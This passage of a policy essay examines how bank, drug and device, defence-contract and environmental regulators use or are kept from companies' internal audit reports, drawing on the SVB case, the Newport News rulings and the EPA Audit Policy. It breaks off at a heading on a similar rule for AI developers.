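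In November 2021, the new team reported that internal audit's oversight of liquidity, the bank's ability to find cash when depositors want it, was weak. In May 2022, it issued a "matter requiring immediate attention", the more urgent of the examiners' two kinds of formal finding, on the effectiveness of internal audit. The internal auditors had not adequately covered the bank's independent risk department, whose job was to challenge the managers taking the risks, or the bank's preparations for the stricter rules that apply to large banks.

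The internal auditors had noticed some of the problems. The Federal Reserve's letter with the May findings, *SVBFG and SVB Governance and Risk Management Target Supervisory Letter* (2022), cites internal audits and breaches of the bank's own risk measures as evidence of weak risk management. It also criticises the board for failing to oversee management effectively. But according to Treliant's *Silicon Valley Bank Review*, a consultancy's summary of the examiners' letters, the internal auditors "did not hold SVB senior management accountable" and gave the audit committee too little information to do its job.

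Examiners also compared capital planning across several large banks. The Federal Reserve's *SVBFG 2022 LFBO Horizontal Capital Review Supervisory Letter* (2022) describes internal audit's risk assessment method as not specific enough to identify the risks in SVB's capital planning.

In October 2022, federal and Californian examiners reviewed Silicon Valley Bank's internal audit function against the supervisory guidance in SR 03-5 and SR 13-1. They judged it "not fully effective" in the Federal Reserve's *SVBFG and SVB Internal Audit Target Supervisory Letter* (2022), which they sent to the board on 27 December. They cited material weaknesses in how the function assessed risks, decided what to audit, monitored the bank between audits and carried out its audits.

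Several of these weaknesses concerned which areas the auditors examined. Examiners compared internal audit's coverage with the risks the bank faced and found that the auditors had paid too little attention to the risk department. Reperformance alone would probably not have revealed this.

They found it late, however, and did not get it fixed. In the autumn of 2021, the new team considered rating SVB's governance and controls as deficient. The previous team had rated the company satisfactory only a few months earlier, so the examiners and their superiors decided they didn't yet have enough support for such a low rating, and they did not issue it until August 2022. The supervisors then planned an informal enforcement agreement with the bank. The agreement was still a draft when SVB failed almost seven months later, partly because several agencies and departments had to contribute and partly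 because the supervisors were considering whether to wait for further examinations.

The Federal Reserve (2023) blamed SVB's board and managers first. It also concluded that supervisors hadn't made the bank fix its problems quickly enough, and that a shift in policy had made supervision less assertive. Staff told the reviewers they had felt pressure to reduce the burden on banks and to collect more evidence before acting.

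The Federal Reserve's Inspector General, who investigates the agency independently, took a different view of the causes. Davis Polk's *Silicon Valley Bank failure*, a law firm's comparison of the two reports, describes him as more critical of the supervisory staff and notes that he did not blame a less assertive culture. His office's *Material Loss Review of Silicon Valley Bank* (2023) recommended guidance requiring examiners of large banks to look at relevant financial indicators as well as forward-looking risks.

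The SVB case suggests that a supervisor can take years to discover that an internal audit function is inadequate, particularly when the company is growing fast. Examiners spent fewer hours on SVB between 2017 and 2019, despite its rapid growth, and cancelled some examinations during the pandemic. The case is weak evidence against relying on internal audit, because the Federal Reserve, in its account of its supervision, does not claim that such reliance caused examiners to miss SVB's problems.

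### The supervisory principles of 2025 and 2026

In November 2025, the Federal Reserve released instructions that make examiners rely more on internal audit when deciding whether a bank has fixed a problem. In the memo *Statement of Supervisory Operating Principles*, two senior supervision officials, Aiken and Williams (2025), told examiners not to repeat internal audit's validation of a fix unless they had rated internal audit unsatisfactory. Once the bank had fully fixed a problem, examiners were to close the finding without waiting to see whether the fix lasted. They would monitor the fix afterwards and hold the bank accountable if the problem returned.

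The Federal Reserve replaced this memo in April 2026. *Updated Statement of Supervisory Operating Principles* (Guynn and Williams, 2026) allows examiners to validate a bank's fix themselves in more circumstances: if internal audit, or an individual internal auditor, is ineffective or unsatisfactory, if the bank has no internal audit function, or if internal audit hasn't validated the fix. Examiners must also assess internal audit's validation before they rely on it, whereas under the 2025 wording a satisfactory rating for the function seemed to be enough.

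In another respect, the new version gives examiners less to do. It tells them not to test whether a fix lasts, and it drops the earlier instruction to monitor this after closing the finding. If the fix fails, they should issue a new finding or take stronger action.

Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, defended the 2025 principles by saying the agency was "sharpening" its focus, not narrowing it, according to Reg Report's *New sharpened focus for Fed examiners released* (2025). The principles direct examiners towards risks that could seriously damage a bank's finances and away from paperwork that doesn't matter to its safety. If internal auditors have competently confirmed that a bank repaired its loan records, an examiner who repeats the work has less time to examine how a rise in interest rates would affect the bank. A bank also has less reason to fix problems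 promptly if examiners will keep the finding open for another year after the fix.

Others were more wary. Roland's *US Fed supervisors told to defer to bank's own enforcement audits* (2025) called the statement "bank-friendly". Governor Michael Barr, who had led the review of SVB, cautioned against narrowing oversight, according to a summary by the law firm Orrick (2025). *FRB's New Supervisory Operating Principles* (2025), by the accounting firm Forvis Mazars, notes that tension may arise when internal auditors and examiners disagree about whether a problem is fixed.

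The new role may also put more pressure on the internal auditors, because managers have much more to gain from a favourable report when it can help end an enforcement action. A supervisor can partly guard against this by reading the working papers, so the 2026 requirement to assess each validation is an improvement.

How long somebody tests a fix can make a large difference. Suppose examiners order a bank to review its cash forecast every month, and the staff skip the review in one month out of four, at random. An internal auditor who checks a single month has a 75% chance of finding nothing wrong. Over six months the chance is

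0.75⁶ ≈ 0.18, or 18%,

and over a year it is about 3%. SR 13-1 expects internal audit to test fixes over "an appropriate period of time", and it remains in force. Its covering letter, the Federal Reserve's *Supplemental Policy Statement on the Internal Audit Function and Its Outsourcing* (2013), records a revision in October 2025 that removed references to reputational risk. Under the 2026 principles, then, the bank's own employees are the main people who test whether a fix lasts. If they check only one month, the supervisor may not learn of the failure until it does some harm.

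Whether examiners rely on internal audit depends heavily on their opinion of it, as the case of SVB shows. If the 2025 principles had applied in 2020, and examiners had thought as well of SVB's internal audit as they did of its risk management overall, they would have accepted internal audit's confirmation that problems were fixed. By the end of 2022 they had judged internal audit "not fully effective", which fits neither category in SR 13-1. An examiner could reasonably have argued that this judgment barred reliance, but the bank could have replied that the function was not "unsatisfactory" either.

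Under the 2026 memo, if a bank finds and reports a problem itself and promptly starts a reasonable repair, examiners will also by default make a nonbinding observation instead of a formal finding. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Federal Reserve Board Clarifies and Amplifies Supervisory Operating Principles* (2026) describes this as a presumption of more favourable treatment. The presumption gives managers a reason to want internal auditors who find problems early, but the supervisor has less leverage over a bank that starts a repair and does not finish it.

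Other parts of the memo may make it harder to discover a weak internal audit function. Under the memo, examiners of the largest banks should no longer compare practices across several banks unless a senior official decides that the benefits outweigh the costs. A comparison of this kind exposed the flaw in how SVB's internal auditors assessed capital planning. Examiners may also issue a formal finding on safety grounds only if the deficiency has caused significant financial harm or would create a significant probability of such harm if the bank didn't fix it in time.

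A weak internal audit function may not meet that test until something else has gone wrong. In May 2022, examiners could show that SVB's internal auditors had neglected the risk department, but might have struggled to show that this neglect alone would probably cause a large loss. The principles allow exceptions, and an examiner could argue that poor auditing at a fast-growing bank is dangerous in itself. If examiners hesitate to make that argument, they may keep accepting validations from internal auditors they already know are weak.

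## Regulators' access to internal audit reports: the FDA and US defence contract auditors

American bank examiners expect to see whatever a bank's internal auditors write, but many other regulators see much less. Internal auditors may leave out anything that could lead to a penalty if a regulator reads their reports. But a regulator that doesn't read the reports can't tell whether the auditors do good work, so it has little reason to reduce its own checks.

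For decades, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medicines and medical devices, chose not to read most internal audit reports. It only recently ended this policy for device makers. The Defense Contract Audit Agency (DCAA), which checks what military suppliers charge the US government, tried to obtain suppliers' internal audit reports and lost in court.

### The FDA's policy on quality audits

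Many FDA-regulated companies have a quality assurance unit, separate from the production staff, that audits whether those staff follow company procedures. In Compliance Policy Guide 130.300, the FDA (2007) tells inspectors not to read or copy these audit reports on routine visits. The agency had announced this policy in 1978 with its rules for laboratory studies, and again in 1996 with its rules for medical devices. It wanted to encourage companies to carry out "candid and meaningful" audits.

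Inspectors may instead ask a company to certify in writing that it carried out the audits and made any necessary corrections. Inspectors can still read the audit reports in litigation, under a warrant, or when they have a specific reason to investigate the sponsor or monitor of a clinical trial. Regulations also require companies to keep records of their investigations into product failures and manufacturing errors, and inspectors can read those records.

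Suppose an internal audit at an infusion pump company finds that the night shift skips a leak test. Under this policy, an inspector on a routine visit would not see the audit report. If a pump later leaked in a hospital, the inspector could read the company's investigation of the leak, but by then a patient might have received the wrong dose.

According to FDA guidance, a drug maker can discard the report of a routine audit once it has verified all the corrections, but it must keep records of the corrections. For example, if an audit leads the company to mix a drug for longer, inspectors can see the new production instructions.

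### The end of the exemption for device makers

The policy guide doesn't bind the FDA, but the regulations also gave device makers an exemption for internal quality audits, supplier audits and management reviews, in which senior managers assess the company's quality system. The exemption ended on 2 February 2026, when a new device quality regulation took effect.

Many companies had asked the FDA to keep internal audit reports exempt from its inspections. Several argued that the reports would otherwise become less complete or less useful, according to the FDA's *Medical Devices Quality System Regulation Amendments* (2024). The FDA refused mainly because it wanted its rules to match those of other countries, where regulators and the organisations that audit for them could already see these records. It added that handing over the records would not be a large burden, because companies keep them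 anyway, and that its inspectors could already see the complaints and defects behind a management review and any corrections that followed an audit.

The argument about other countries is strong for a company that exports its pumps, since foreign regulators can already see its reports, but weaker for one that sells only in the United States. The argument about corrections also raises the question of what the FDA gains from the reports. The main gain is probably that inspectors can find problems a company noticed and decided not to correct, and audits that found nothing because nobody looked properly.

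The FDA did not answer the worry about candour directly. It said that strong internal audits were fundamental to a culture of quality, which it expects companies to embrace. The FDA Group, a consultancy that helps companies comply with the new regulation, claims that the old exemption let companies document problems candidly. Neither the agency nor the consultancy offers measurements to support its position.

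The policy guide is still on the FDA's website, with a notice that it predates the new regulation. The older policy therefore appears to still apply to drug makers and other companies that the device regulation doesn't cover.

### The Newport News rulings

The US military buys many ships and weapons under "cost-plus" contracts, which pay the supplier's costs plus a fee. A supplier with poor controls may therefore charge the government for its own mistakes. The Defense Contract Audit Agency (DCAA) audits the costs, and an internal audit report on the supplier's accounting system could help it decide which costs to examine.

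Newport News Shipbuilding did about 98% of its work for the US government and had nine internal auditors. In October 1986, the Defense Contract Audit Agency (DCAA) subpoenaed the internal auditors' schedules, working papers and reports, and records of what the company had done about their recommendations. The company refused. In *United States of America v. Newport News Shipbuilding and Dry Dock Company* (1988), the federal appeals court for the Fourth Circuit ruled that DCAA's subpoena power did not cover these audits.

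DCAA relied on two statutes that gave it access to contractors' records. Judge Wilkinson, who wrote the opinion, concluded that Congress had passed both so that the government could verify costs. One followed a 1940s scandal in which a defence subcontractor had allegedly charged a general's Cadillac and the redecoration of his apartment as business expenses. Invoices and time sheets can expose such charges, but the company's internal audits contained its auditors' opinions of whole departments rather than of any particular contract.

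DCAA also argued that the government helped pay for the internal auditors through overhead charges, so it should be able to see the work it was paying for. The court replied that the same argument would let DCAA read the work of the company's lawyers and directors, whose pay was also part of the overhead. DCAA could check what the internal audit department cost without reading its reports.

The court remarked that internal auditing depends on "the candor that confidentiality allows", but it did not decide the case on that ground. It said the government could demand such reports if a statute or contract specifically allowed it. It also noted that the Defense Department's Inspector General, who investigates fraud and waste, has a much broader subpoena power. So internal auditors at Newport News could not be sure the government would never read their reports.

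Later in 1988, the same court let DCAA obtain the company's tax returns and financial statements because these would help it check the costs the company claimed.

### How often DCAA asked for internal audits

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, later examined seven large defence companies. GAO's *Defense Contract Audits* (2011) found that the companies had carried out 1,125 internal audits in 2008 and 2009, of which 520 were relevant to the controls over defence contracts. The companies estimated that DCAA had asked for the reports on 115 of these 520 audits, or 22%. One DCAA team raised that share by requesting every report from one company, including all 44 relevant ones. At the other six companies, DCAA asked for 71 of 476 relevant reports, or 15%.

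DCAA could not say how many reports it had received, because it generally kept no record of its requests or the companies' refusals. Six of the companies had policies of showing DCAA at least some reports. Four of those six let DCAA's auditors read reports and take notes but not keep copies, and two withheld the working papers. The seventh refused all access and cited the 1988 ruling.

The ruling only partly explained the low number of requests. Five of the companies gave DCAA little more than the titles of their internal audits, so its auditors often couldn't tell which were relevant. Companies usually required DCAA to link a request to a specific DCAA audit. Members of three DCAA teams thought internal audit reports were not critical to their work and lacked useful detail. They also believed, wrongly according to GAO, that auditing standards restricted them from relying on other people's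 work.

DCAA had some influence even without a subpoena. It reported the seventh company's refusal as a deficiency in the company's accounting system, because DCAA could not establish whether the company monitored its own controls effectively. Another company had also refused all access but began letting DCAA read its reports after the agency challenged the policy in 2009.

GAO wanted DCAA to use the internal audit reports to judge risks and plan its tests, but did not suggest that internal audit could replace DCAA's work.

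### The 2013 law

Congress responded in section 832 of the National Defense Authorization Act for 2013. The Senate's version would have allowed DCAA to hold a refusal against a company when assessing the company's business systems, such as accounting and purchasing. The final law left this out, according to *Déjà Vu* (2013), a summary by the law firm Crowell & Moring. *Smash Grab Redux*, in the National Law Review, says the proposed change would have effectively overruled the Newport News decisions.

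The final law gave DCAA no new power to make companies hand over internal audit reports. Under the text reproduced on Wifcon, a website on federal contracting, DCAA must record in writing why it needs a report, keep a copy of the request, and note the company's answer and any reason for refusing. It may use the reports only to evaluate and test the company's internal controls and the reliability of its business systems.

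The law also gives companies a reason to cooperate. If DCAA finds a company's internal controls sound, it should rely more on the company's systems or test less, as appropriate. Internal audit reports can support that finding but can't be its only basis, so DCAA must still gather some evidence of its own.

The limit on use could matter a great deal. In 2011, some DCAA auditors told GAO that they used internal audits to identify costs that the government should not pay. Suppose the kitchen equipment wholesaler sells field kitchens to the army under a cost-plus contract, and its internal auditors discover that it charged the army for a staff party. DCAA can use the report to conclude that the wholesaler's controls over expenses are weak. On a plain reading of the law, it may not use the report to claim the money back. But nothing in section 832 stops DCAA from examining the expense records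 and finding the charge there.

DCAA was slow to put the law into practice. GAO's *Defense Contract Audit Agency* (2014) examined eight randomly selected requests and found that none had all the required records. DCAA's guidance did not define the allowed uses of the reports until the agency revised it in May 2015. In its annual report to Congress that year, DCAA still sought changes to give it greater access to internal audits, according to Inside Government Contracts' *DCAA's 4th Annual Report to Congress Will Look Familiar to Many* (2015).

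Under DCAA's current manual (2025), a contact person for each major company obtains a list of its internal audits twice a year, with enough detail to show which might affect government contracts. The contact person then requests the relevant reports and explains how each would help DCAA understand the company's controls and assess risks. The company may provide a copy or only let DCAA take notes. DCAA tracks the company's responses to these requests and records how useful each report was.

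Companies and DCAA may still disagree about the limits of its access. The law mentions "evaluating and testing" controls, and the manual adds "understanding" them. *DCAA Access to Internal Audits*, by Redstone GCI, a consultancy critical of DCAA, quotes guidance in which DCAA says it assesses a company's controls in every audit. On that reading, DCAA could ask for almost any internal audit that concerns controls, although a company that refused could still cite the 1988 ruling.

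### Privilege and sharing with regulators

Companies also worry that people other than the regulator will get the reports. If a patient sued the pump maker, a report about skipped leak tests would be valuable evidence. A legal privilege would let the company withhold it from the patient's lawyers.

Some American courts have recognised a "self-critical analysis" privilege for candid internal reviews. In an early case, *Bredice v. Doctors Hospital* (1970), a federal court protected the minutes of meetings where hospital staff reviewed patients' care. The court reasoned that doctors would not criticise each other's work frankly if patients could use their words in malpractice suits.

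Many other courts have refused to apply the privilege, partly because it hides relevant evidence from people who may have been harmed. Another reason is that companies have good reasons to review their own safety whether or not the results stay secret, as a federal appeals court argued in *Dowling v. American Hawaiian Cruises* (1992). A shipping company that stopped inspecting its decks to avoid creating evidence would probably have more accidents and lawsuits. Courts have been especially reluctant to apply the privilege when a government agency asks for the documents, so it gives companies little protection against regulators. Some US states have separate privilege laws for environmental audits.

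Attorney-client privilege is much more secure. It can cover an internal investigation a company carries out to get legal advice, but it usually doesn't cover routine internal audits. A company that voluntarily shows a privileged document to a regulator generally loses the privilege against everyone else. A few courts have let companies give up the privilege for the regulator alone, known as "selective waiver", but most federal appeals courts that have considered it have refused.

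Congress made an exception for banks in 2006, allowing them to share privileged documents with their supervisors without losing the privilege against others. For example, if a bank gives its supervisor its lawyers' report on fraud in the loan department, it can still withhold the report from shareholders who sue it. The exception does not make an ordinary internal audit report privileged or limit how the supervisor can use what it learns.

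### Whether access makes reports less candid

There is very little measured evidence of how much a regulator's access affects what internal auditors write. The device makers who wrote to the FDA were predicting their own behaviour and had an interest in keeping the exemption. The Newport News ruling's remark about candour was a judge's general observation.

GAO's review of defence companies provides a little evidence that internal auditors can keep good records even when the government has access to them. Five companies let GAO examine 25 sets of working papers, and it found extensive records of interviews and tests. But the companies chose whether to take part, and a company with poor or deliberately vague papers had more reason to refuse. GAO also couldn't see what the auditors had left out.

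Reports can list few findings for reasons other than the government's access to them. One of the companies routinely reported only two to four findings per audit, while others had many reports with more than ten. The first company's audit officials said its managers wanted to read only about the most important problems. A researcher who knew only the number of findings might wrongly blame the government's access for the low count.

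The FDA's new regulation makes it possible to better study whether regulators' access makes audit reports less candid. Before 2026, some device makers already showed their reports to foreign regulators, while companies that sold only in the United States often had less outside scrutiny. If access reduces candor, the US-only companies' reports should have become shorter after February 2026 compared with the exporters' reports. Researchers would need the companies' cooperation to read the older reports, and would have to check the findings against complaints and product failures, because a shorter report might just mean that the factory had improved.

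Even if access does make reports less candid, it may be worth the loss. Suppose a company's internal auditors find 30 serious problems in a year. If no regulator reads their reports, they write down all 30 and the company fixes 60% of them, or 18. If a regulator reads the reports and presses the company to act, it fixes 90% of the problems the auditors write down. Access then leads to more repairs as long as

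number written down × 0.9 > 18,

so the auditors can leave out up to nine problems before the company would be better off without the regulator. But if the company would have fixed 90% anyway, any loss of candour makes matters worse. This assumes that a problem never gets fixed unless somebody writes it down. In practice, an auditor who doesn't want to put a problem in writing may tell the factory manager in person, so the loss could be smaller.

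Access is therefore most useful at companies that ignore their own auditors, and the regulator can't easily identify these companies without some access.

### Partial access

The FDA and DCAA have used several arrangements between full access and none.

| What the regulator can see | Where it applies | What it could miss |
|---|---|---|
| Certification that audits took place | FDA policy for routine inspections | Careless audits |
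| A list of audits | DCAA, at major companies | What the auditors found |
| Records of corrections | FDA rules for drug makers | Problems the company decided to ignore |
| Reports without working papers | Two of the defence companies in GAO's study | Findings that the evidence doesn't support, or that the report omits |
| Reports only for specific causes | FDA exceptions for clinical trials | Problems that have not yet caused suspicion |

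A certificate is the least threatening to internal auditors but also the least informative. The pump maker could truthfully certify that it had audited the night shift even if the auditor had spent ten minutes there. A regulator can use a certificate or a list to help plan an inspection, but neither is a good reason to skip the leak tests.

A regulator can learn more from a report. If the internal auditors say that they watched 40 leak tests and the workers did 38 correctly, an inspector can focus on what went wrong with the other two. But the inspector needs the working papers to check that the auditors watched 40 tests and to see whether they recorded anything the report leaves out. Without these papers, an outsider shouldn't rely on the report in the ISA 610 sense, but can still use it to assess risks.

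Letting regulators read internal audit reports only for cause protects candour less than it seems to. An internal auditor who finds a fault that could kill someone knows that it could later lead to an investigation or a lawsuit, and that someone might then read the report. The auditor may therefore describe the fault vaguely, while staying frank about minor problems, such as untidy paperwork, that are less likely to have those consequences. The regulator also gets the report only after it has become suspicious.

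How much other restrictions help depends on whom the internal auditor fears. Letting a regulator read reports but not copy them makes it harder for competitors or people suing the company to get them from the regulator, but it does little to reassure an auditor who fears the regulator. A limit on how the regulator can use a report, as in the 2013 law, addresses that fear more directly, but only if companies believe the agency will respect it. Neither restriction protects an auditor whose managers would punish an honest report.

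A regulator that mainly wants to know whether internal audit works could read a random sample of reports, with their working papers, at the company's offices. If a company produces 30 reports a year and the evidence in 10 of them is poor, a regulator that reads three has about a 72% chance of picking at least one of the poor reports, and one that reads six has about a 93% chance. The company's auditors would still know that the regulator might read any of their reports, but most of the reports would stay inside the company. The regulator would need a complete list to choose from, because otherwise the company could leave out its worst audits.

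## The EPA Audit Policy: reduced penalties for violations a company finds and reports

The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) offers companies lower penalties if they find and disclose their own violations of environmental law and repair the damage. It doesn't normally ask for internal audit reports, while regulators of medical devices and military suppliers have argued with companies over who may read them.

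The EPA adopted this Audit Policy in December 1995 and revised it in 2000. The revised text, *Incentives for Self-Policing* (2000), is still current, and the agency updated its answers to common questions about it in 2021. The policy guides how EPA staff settle cases, but they may depart from it, and a company can't enforce it in court.

The policy defines an environmental audit as a "systematic, documented, periodic and objective review" by the company. It gives no criteria for judging the auditors' competence or objectivity, whereas an accounting firm has to assess both before it uses internal audit's work. The EPA can be less strict because a company rarely has a reason to invent a violation. But the company does have a reason to lie about when and how it found the violation and whether it has fixed it, so the EPA still needs a way to check those claims.

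### The two parts of a penalty

The EPA generally divides a civil penalty into two parts. The economic benefit part covers what the company gained by breaking the law, for example by putting off buying a filter. The gravity part is a punishment based on how serious the violation was.

A company that meets all nine of the policy's conditions pays no gravity penalty. If it meets every condition except systematic discovery, perhaps because an employee noticed the violation by chance, the EPA reduces the gravity penalty by 75%.

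The EPA can still collect the economic benefit in both cases, though it may waive a trivial amount. It says that companies that expect to lose the gain have more reason to comply on time, and that collecting it keeps competitors who obeyed the law from losing business to a company that saved money by breaking it.

### The nine conditions

1. The company found the violation through an environmental audit or a compliance management system, meaning an organised effort to prevent, detect and correct violations.
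2. The company found it voluntarily, and not through monitoring that a law, permit or settlement required.
3. The company disclosed it in writing within 21 days of discovery, or sooner if the law required.
4. The company acted before an inspection, a complaint or a whistleblower's report, and before a regulator was about to find the violation anyway.
5. The company corrected the violation within 60 days of discovery, or told the EPA in writing that it needed longer, and remedied any harm.
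6. The company agreed in writing to take steps to prevent a recurrence.
7. The same or a closely related violation had not occurred at that facility in the past three years, or as part of a pattern across the company's facilities in the past five.
8. The violation did not cause serious actual harm, create an imminent and substantial danger, or breach an order or settlement.
9. The company cooperated and gave the EPA the information it needed to apply the policy.

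The 21 days begin when any officer, employee or agent of the facility has an objectively reasonable basis to believe that a violation may have occurred. If an internal auditor sees leaking drums of solvent on 3 March, the company has until 24 March to disclose the leak, even if the auditor doesn't finish the report until May. A company that plans to audit many sites can agree with the EPA in advance on a longer period.

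The company must discover the violation voluntarily, which excludes a lot of routine checking. A factory gets no relief for a violation that its legally required emissions monitor detects. The same usually applies to violations found in an audit that a settlement requires, unless the audit is part of a comprehensive environmental management system.

The EPA has seldom used the exclusion for serious harm, although it looks broad. Nearly 28,000 facilities disclosed violations between 1995 and 2020, and the agency refused relief on this ground fewer than a dozen times, according to EPA figures reported in EHS Daily Advisor. One refusal involved a release that forced people nearby to evacuate, and another involved an employee's death. These figures don't show how often companies kept quiet about a serious violation because they expected a refusal.

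### Criminal cases and audit reports

The EPA generally won't recommend that prosecutors charge a company that meets the last eight conditions, acts in good faith and adopts a systematic way to prevent further violations. The company loses this protection if its senior managers knowingly took part in the violation or deliberately ignored it, or if managers commonly concealed or condoned violations. The EPA may still recommend charges against individuals, and the Department of Justice makes the final decision on whether to prosecute.

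The EPA also promises not to request or use an audit report to start an investigation, a practice that dates from 1986. If it has other reasons to suspect a violation, it can seek any relevant information. It may also ask for a report if it can't otherwise tell whether the company qualifies for relief. A company that discloses a possible crime must hand over the part of the report that revealed it.

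The promise covers the auditors' analysis, conclusions and recommendations, but the policy's definition of an audit report leaves out the data they collected. If the auditors in the solvent case tested the soil, the promise would protect their opinion of the site manager but not the laboratory results.

### When disclosure pays

Suppose the kitchen equipment wholesaler's subsidiary in Ohio saved $100,000 by storing used solvents illegally, and its internal auditors discover the problem. The gravity penalty would be $500,000, and cleaning up the site would cost $200,000. Suppose also that the managers care only about money.

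If the subsidiary discloses and meets all nine conditions, it pays the economic benefit and the clean-up, or $300,000. If it does nothing and someone finds out, it pays all three amounts, or $800,000. With a probability p of detection, the expected cost of concealment is

p × $800,000.

Disclosure is therefore cheaper only if p is greater than 300 ÷ 800, or 37.5%. With the 75% reduction, the subsidiary would also pay $125,000 of the gravity penalty, so disclosure would be cheaper only if p were above about 53%. Without any reduction, disclosure would cost the full $800,000 and would at best break even, if detection were certain.

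The waiver does little to encourage disclosure when detection is unlikely. If the probability of detection, p, is 10%, the expected cost of concealment is $80,000. Disclosure would be cheaper only if the gravity penalty for companies that get caught exceeded $2.7 million.

A cautious subsidiary might also clean up the site without telling anyone. This costs $200,000, plus the $600,000 penalty if someone later discovers the old violation. Suppose the chance of detection is 50% if the drums stay and 10% once they are gone. Concealment then costs an expected $400,000, disclosure costs $300,000, and the quiet clean-up costs

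$200,000 + 0.1 × $600,000 = $260,000.

The quiet clean-up removes the pollution, but the EPA doesn't learn that the subsidiary broke the law and can't warn other companies with the same problem. Disclosure is better for the company than the quiet clean-up only if the chance of detection after the clean-up is above about 17%.

The incentive to audit is weaker still. Suppose the chance of detection is 50%, the managers can't quietly clean up the violation, and the chance that the site has this violation is 20%. An audit that is certain to find any such violation saves $100,000 in one case out of five, so it's worth at most $20,000 to the subsidiary. If the chance of detection were below 37.5%, the managers would conceal whatever the auditors found, so paying for the audit would save them nothing.

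Real managers may also worry about prison or their reputations. A manager who hides a known violation risks prosecution, which makes concealment less attractive than it looks from these numbers. But disclosure may also lead to lawsuits from neighbours or bad publicity, since the EPA publishes the agreements it reaches under the policy.

### Automatic processing of disclosures

In December 2015, the EPA launched eDisclosure, a website that processes most civil disclosures automatically. It sorts them into two categories.

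The first category covers most violations of the Emergency Planning and Community Right-to-Know Act, which requires companies to report the hazardous chemicals they hold. It excludes violations that gave the company a significant economic benefit and failures to report chemical releases. If the company certifies that it meets all the conditions, the system sends a notice that the matter is resolved without a penalty. The notice is valid only if the disclosure is accurate and complete, and the EPA spot-checks these cases.

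For the second category, which includes the solvent drums, the company gets only a letter acknowledging the disclosure. The EPA screens these disclosures for crimes and immediate dangers, but it decides whether the company qualifies for a lower penalty only if it later considers enforcement. The subsidiary might therefore spend $200,000 on a clean-up without knowing whether it will get the waiver.

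The first category is close to what auditors call reliance. The EPA limits the risk by reserving automatic treatment mainly for failures to file reports, which an inspector can check later without having seen the site at the time.

### What the disclosure figures show

By October 1999, about 670 organisations had disclosed actual or potential violations at more than 2,700 facilities under the policy. In the EPA's survey of companies that had used the policy, 88% of respondents said they would use it again. A company whose penalty the EPA has just waived is likely to be satisfied, and the survey doesn't show why other companies didn't use it.

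In a 1995 Price Waterhouse survey that the EPA cites, more than 90% of the companies that audited said one reason was to find and correct violations before government inspectors found them. More than half of the respondents said they would audit more in exchange for lower penalties. The companies were describing their own intentions and stood to gain from lower penalties, but their answers fit the calculation, in which the threat of detection and the waiver both matter.

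By 2018, companies were making about 545 disclosures a year through eDisclosure, according to *EPA Announces Renewed Emphasis on Self-Disclosure of Violations* (2018), a summary by the law firm Winston & Strawn. More than half concerned the emergency planning act, as one would expect if companies mainly disclose violations that are cheap to correct. Suppose a company saved $1,000 by forgetting to file a chemical inventory, and the violation would cost $2,000 to correct and carries a $30,000 gravity penalty. Disclosing it would cost $3,000 and being caught would cost $33,000, so disclosure is worthwhile if the chance of detection is above 3 ÷ 33, or about 9%, compared with 37.5% for the solvent drums.

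Automatic processing may be another reason, since it gives a quick and predictable result for filing violations. Missed filings are also easier to recognise than many kinds of pollution. The figures alone don't show how much each explanation matters, or how many violations companies found but didn't report.

The count was similar in fiscal 2025. The EPA's *FY25 Annual Report Enforcement and Compliance* (2026) lists 538 voluntary disclosures or agreements with new owners, covering 957 facilities. The two counts aren't quite comparable, because new owners disclose outside the website.

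### "Compliance first" and the risk of detection

In December 2025, the acting head of the EPA's enforcement office told staff to start every case by asking how to achieve compliance most quickly and efficiently. His memo, *Reinforcing a “Compliance First” Orientation for Compliance Assurance and Civil Enforcement Activities* (Pritzlaff, 2025), promoted voluntary audits and self-reporting under the phrase "find and fix" but did not change the Audit Policy's nine conditions.

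He did change the enforcement around them. Staff may now find a violation only where the law is clear, and must refer any ambiguity to more senior officials. They also need approval from the head of enforcement before proposing an outside audit in a settlement. Outsiders may therefore do less checking of a company after it has polluted, and the EPA may have to rely more on what the company's own staff report. The memo still allows immediate formal enforcement in emergencies and for knowing, repeated violations.

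Clearer definitions of a violation could help companies decide what to disclose. But if the memo makes penalties less likely, it also weakens the reason to disclose. If it cut the Ohio subsidiary's chance of being caught and penalised from 40% to 20%, the expected cost of concealment would fall from $320,000 to $160,000, making disclosure, at $300,000, the more expensive choice. One EPA employee predicted that the guidance would "stop all meaningful cases in their tracks", according to Bogardus's *Trump EPA preaches ‘compliance first.’ Does that mean enforcement last?* (2025).

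The evidence on enforcement appears contradictory. The EPA concluded 2,127 civil cases in fiscal 2025, the most in nine years. But the Environmental Integrity Project (2026), an advocacy group, counted 16 civil lawsuits in 2025, down from 67 in 2021, 86 in 2017 and 127 in 2013. EDGI, another group critical of the administration, found in *Making America Polluted Again* (2026) that enforcement fell in almost all of the EPA's areas of responsibility in 2025.

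Both sets of figures can be right, because cases can take years to conclude. Bogardus (2026), in *Trump EPA touts enforcement ex staffers credit Biden*, reported that former officials credited the fiscal 2025 results to the previous administration. The fall in lawsuits is probably the better guide for a company deciding whether to disclose, because the company should care more about the cases the EPA is likely to bring next. It is too early to judge the memo's effect on disclosure, since fiscal 2025 ended two months before Pritzlaff issued it.

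Lawyers who advise companies still see the risk, and Mondaq's *EPA Puts Compliance First* (2026) warns companies not to assume that the memo eliminates it.

### State privilege and immunity laws

Some states give companies more protection than the EPA does. Their privilege laws can let a company withhold an environmental audit report even from the government, and their immunity laws limit or remove state penalties for violations the company discloses.

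The EPA opposes both privilege and immunity for audits. Like many courts, it objects to privilege mainly on the ground that it hides evidence. It also argues that immunity prevents states from imposing penalties that match the seriousness of the violation. Supporters of these protections can reply that the EPA's own policy is discretionary. Mondaq's *Environmental Self-Audits*, by lawyers who recommend such audits, describes the state programmes as historically more predictable.

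Immunity strengthens the incentive to disclose a violation, while privilege weakens it. If immunity removed every penalty for the solvent drums, disclosure would cost the subsidiary only the $200,000 clean-up, which would be cheaper than concealment if the chance of detection were above 25%. The subsidiary would also keep the $100,000 it saved by breaking the law. If privilege cuts the chance that anyone can prove the violation from 40% to 30%, the expected cost of concealment falls to $240,000, which is less than disclosure costs under the EPA's policy. Privilege might still persuade the company to audit, but the public would gain only if the company then fixed what it found.

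State protection typically doesn't prevent federal enforcement. The EPA generally defers to a state that reduces penalties for disclosed violations if the state's policy meets federal minimum requirements, but it reserves the right to act, for example against crimes or serious threats to health. According to the EPA, every federal court that had considered a privilege for environmental audits in a government investigation by 2000 had rejected it.

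### What a similar rule for AI developers would need

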